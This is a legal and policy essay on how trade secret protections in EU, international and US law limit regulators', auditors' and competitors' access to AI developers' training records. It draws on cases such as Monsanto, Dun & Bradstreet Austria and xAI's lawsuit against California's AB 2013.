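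Under Article 3(2) of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) preserves rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to the public or to authorities. So if the AI Office demands a model's training records under the AI Act, the employee who hands them over and the official who reads them do not breach the directive. But the directive does not itself create a right to demand information, so Article 3(2) does not help a university auditor who has no other law to rely on.

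International law is similar. Article 39 of the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS) requires member countries to let companies stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing their secrets by dishonest commercial practices. According to a footnote, these practices include breach of contract and breach of confidence.

The article also applies to governments that require secret test data before they approve new medicines or agricultural chemicals. They must protect the data from unfair commercial use, and may disclose it only if disclosure is necessary to protect the public or if they have made sure the data will still be protected from such use. An AI developer can't rely on this rule, because it covers only those two kinds of product. But it shows that the countries that wrote the treaty expected regulators to see secret data, and worried mainly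 about what competitors might do with it.

Oregon requires drug companies to report the costs, profits and reasons behind large price increases. Their trade association, PhRMA, argued that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act overrode the Oregon law. The trial judge rejected that argument, according to the Ninth Circuit's appeal judgment in the case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

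### Who decides whether secrecy justifies a refusal?

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company said that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

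The information the company gave her showed that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had rejected her as a bad risk. She couldn't tell whether the company had made a mistake or described a different calculation from the one it had used. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding year to compare with her own.

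In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information from a customer. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer receives. A country cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance, so an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret was invalid in such cases.

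The customer's right was narrower than the expert had suggested. The company had to explain in plain terms the procedure and principles it had actually applied. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because she might not understand it. The company could meet it by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The judgment covers only people who are the subject of automated decisions, so it gives auditors and competitors no new rights. But lawmakers could use the same procedure for AI models. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a developer trained its model on the questions in a published test, and the developer says that its list of training data is secret. The developer would give a regulator access to the list. The regulator would check whether the list really was secret, search it for the test questions and tell the auditor whether they were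 there, without disclosing the list itself.

This would prevent a developer from ending an inquiry just by calling something a trade secret. It would work less well for open-ended research, in which the auditor does not know what to look for. The regulator would also need enough technical skill to search the records well. The auditor could not easily challenge a conclusion based on documents it had never seen.

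The directive has a partial solution for lawsuits over stolen secrets. A judge can limit confidential documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers. That is reasonable if the other side is an auditor, but if it is a competitor, one of the competitor's own people may see the secret.

### When the American government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and could publish some of it. Whether this was a taking depended on when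 Monsanto had submitted the data:

- before 22 October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise confidentiality, so there was no taking;
- from then until 30 September 1978, the law promised to protect data that a company had marked as secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking;
- after that, the law told companies in advance how the agency would use and disclose their data, and Monsanto submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

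Even for the middle period, Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation, not to block the law.

Tobacco companies defeated a disclosure law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). The Massachusetts law required them to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to health. A federal appeals court in Boston held that this was a taking. The judges did not agree on all the reasons, but the judge writing the lead opinion emphasised that publication would destroy the recipes' value as secrets, and doubted that it would do much for public health.

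In cases like these, courts usually weigh three factors, which Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, applies to AI:

- the owner's economic loss;
- the nature and public purpose of the government's action;
- what the owner could reasonably have expected when it invested.

A law that required confidential filings about future models would be fairly safe on all three. Developers would know the rule before they trained the model, and would lose little if the regulator kept the filings secret. If the law instead made them publish a detailed recipe for a model they had already released, it would be much closer to the Massachusetts case.

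It is less clear whether a state can treat permission to sell a model as fair exchange for disclosing a trade secret. Pesticide makers need government approval before they can sell, but AI developers generally do not. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ability to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit from the government. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous substances and the information needed to judge their hazards. A state could therefore defend a demand for the results of hacking tests more easily than a demand for everything a developer knows about training.

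The Oregon drug case may clarify the law further. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected PhRMA's claim that publishing any trade secret under the state's law would be a taking. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another point, agreed with this result because Oregon's trade secret laws had long included a public interest exception, so no company could reasonably expect absolute protection. PhRMA (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack such expectations. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*.

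### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary has to cover 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- how much data they contain, which can be a range or an estimate for datasets that keep changing;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
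- how the developer cleaned or processed them.

The law covers models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It made two claims under the Fifth Amendment. One was that California was seizing its property outright, as a government does when it builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. The other was that the law damaged the property so badly, and with so little justification, that it amounted to a taking.

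xAI also argued that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it was too vague.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had not shown it had any that the law would expose. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but had not alleged that its own were unique or unusual in size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

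It is hard for a company in this position to describe a secret well enough to prove that it exists without giving it away. But American courts can accept evidence under seal, where the public cannot read it, so xAI could have been more specific.

xAI came closest to winning on free speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, so California did not have to meet the strictest constitutional test. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but that was not enough to suspend the law. He considered the complaint about vagueness premature, and noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

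xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling against xAI would not settle the takings claim. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish their summaries.

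xAI's best argument is that the law applies to models released before it existed. A developer can decide not to release its next model in California, but it cannot take back a release from 2023. xAI also said that it had been operating for a full year before it learned of the rules. Hattingh answers that California already requires many companies to disclose information, for example about the chemicals in cleaning products, and that no AI developer could reasonably have assumed that so new an industry would remain unregulated. This is a good answer for the broad facts in a summary. It would be weaker if California demanded details that no earlier law had asked anyone to reveal.

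Whether xAI has anything to lose also depends on how much detail it must disclose. If it has a new method for filtering data, it can disclose that it filters data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published general summaries. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the state accepts these, xAI will have to explain why its own summary would reveal more. xAI says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is possible if a source is little known, but rivals would learn nothing from "public internet data". More general summaries make the law easier for California to defend, but they also give the public less information.

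California's safety law, SB 53, avoids part of this conflict by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. This makes a takings claim less likely to succeed, but it also lets the developer decide first what counts as secret. A neutral official who could read the removed passages, as in the Austrian case, would be a useful check.

### A regulator, an auditor and a competitor

Suppose a developer discovers that removing a certain kind of web page from its training data cuts training costs by 10%. The consequences of disclosing this depend on who receives the information.

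| Recipient | What protects the secret | The developer's main legal objection | How the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A legal duty of secrecy | The demand is too broad, or the safeguards are too weak | The information leaks |
| Auditor under contract | The contract, and trade secret law if the auditor breaks it | No statute requires access for a private party | The information leaks, or the auditor uses it in later work |
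| Competitor | Licence terms | The government is transferring a valuable asset to a rival | The competitor uses the information as intended |

A regulator has no competing model to improve, so a developer that discloses a trade secret to it loses its advantage only if the secret gets out. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, and the GDPR binds data protection officials to secrecy even after they leave office. In the United States, a developer would have a good claim for compensation if an agency broke a promise of confidentiality.

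An auditor who reveals the method breaches the contract, and the developer can sue. But a small auditing firm may not have enough money to compensate the developer for losing its lead in AI. The auditor might also join a competitor, and it is hard to prove that someone used an idea they remembered from an earlier job.

An American law that made developers admit private auditors to their offices would raise another constitutional question, which is whether the required access is a taking of property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. The court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, so the law would be safer if it made private auditors part of an official inspection.

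A competitor given the method would apply it at once, and the developer would lose its advantage without any leak. In *Monsanto*, competitors could benefit from the company's data without seeing it, because the agency relied on it when assessing their products. Confidentiality terms would only prevent the secret from spreading further, and that protection may be temporary. Under the Samba agreement, a Samba developer's duty of secrecy ended three months after they gave up access to Microsoft's documents.

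The EU court rejected secrecy as a reason to refuse disclosure in the Microsoft case, but rivals received the rules for exchanging messages, not Microsoft's algorithms. The filtering method is more like an algorithm. A developer would have a much stronger case for withholding it from a competitor than from a regulator.

### Can anyone restore a lost secret?

Developers' strongest argument is that disclosure may be irreversible. Competitors who have read a document will still know what was in it after a court orders them to return it. Compensation may also be inadequate, since nobody can say exactly what a lead in AI would have been worth.

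Oregon's record suggests that officials can keep secrets. By May 2020 drug companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, more than four per report on average. PhRMA put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The state may publish a secret if the public interest requires it, but the Ninth Circuit found that the state had not published any since the law passed in 2018. The record is less reassuring about whether companies will limit their claims. They had little reason not to claim secrecy, and the public lost access to thousands of pieces of information.

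These figures cover only what the state chose to publish, but hackers can also steal information from a regulator. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency announced that attackers had broken into its systems and read documents about the vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech. Some of the stolen documents appeared online a few weeks later. A regulator that held files from all the leading AI developers would be a more attractive target.

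The damage from a theft depends on what the thief can do with the files. A company that obtained confidential documents about a vaccine would still need a factory, trained staff and approval for its own product. A company that obtained a training recipe would still need data and a great deal of computing power. But anyone who obtained a model's weights would need only suitable computers to run the model. Experience with medicines therefore supports filing documents and test results confidentially much more than it supports giving a regulator a copy of the weights, which most tests do not require.

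Many secrets also lose their value quickly because competitors catch up. A training method that gives a developer an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, so a regulator could reduce the commercial harm by delaying publication of any information about a model's training. Delay would not make it safe to release the weights of a model that is good at hacking, because an attacker can use an old model against any system that still has the flaws it can find.
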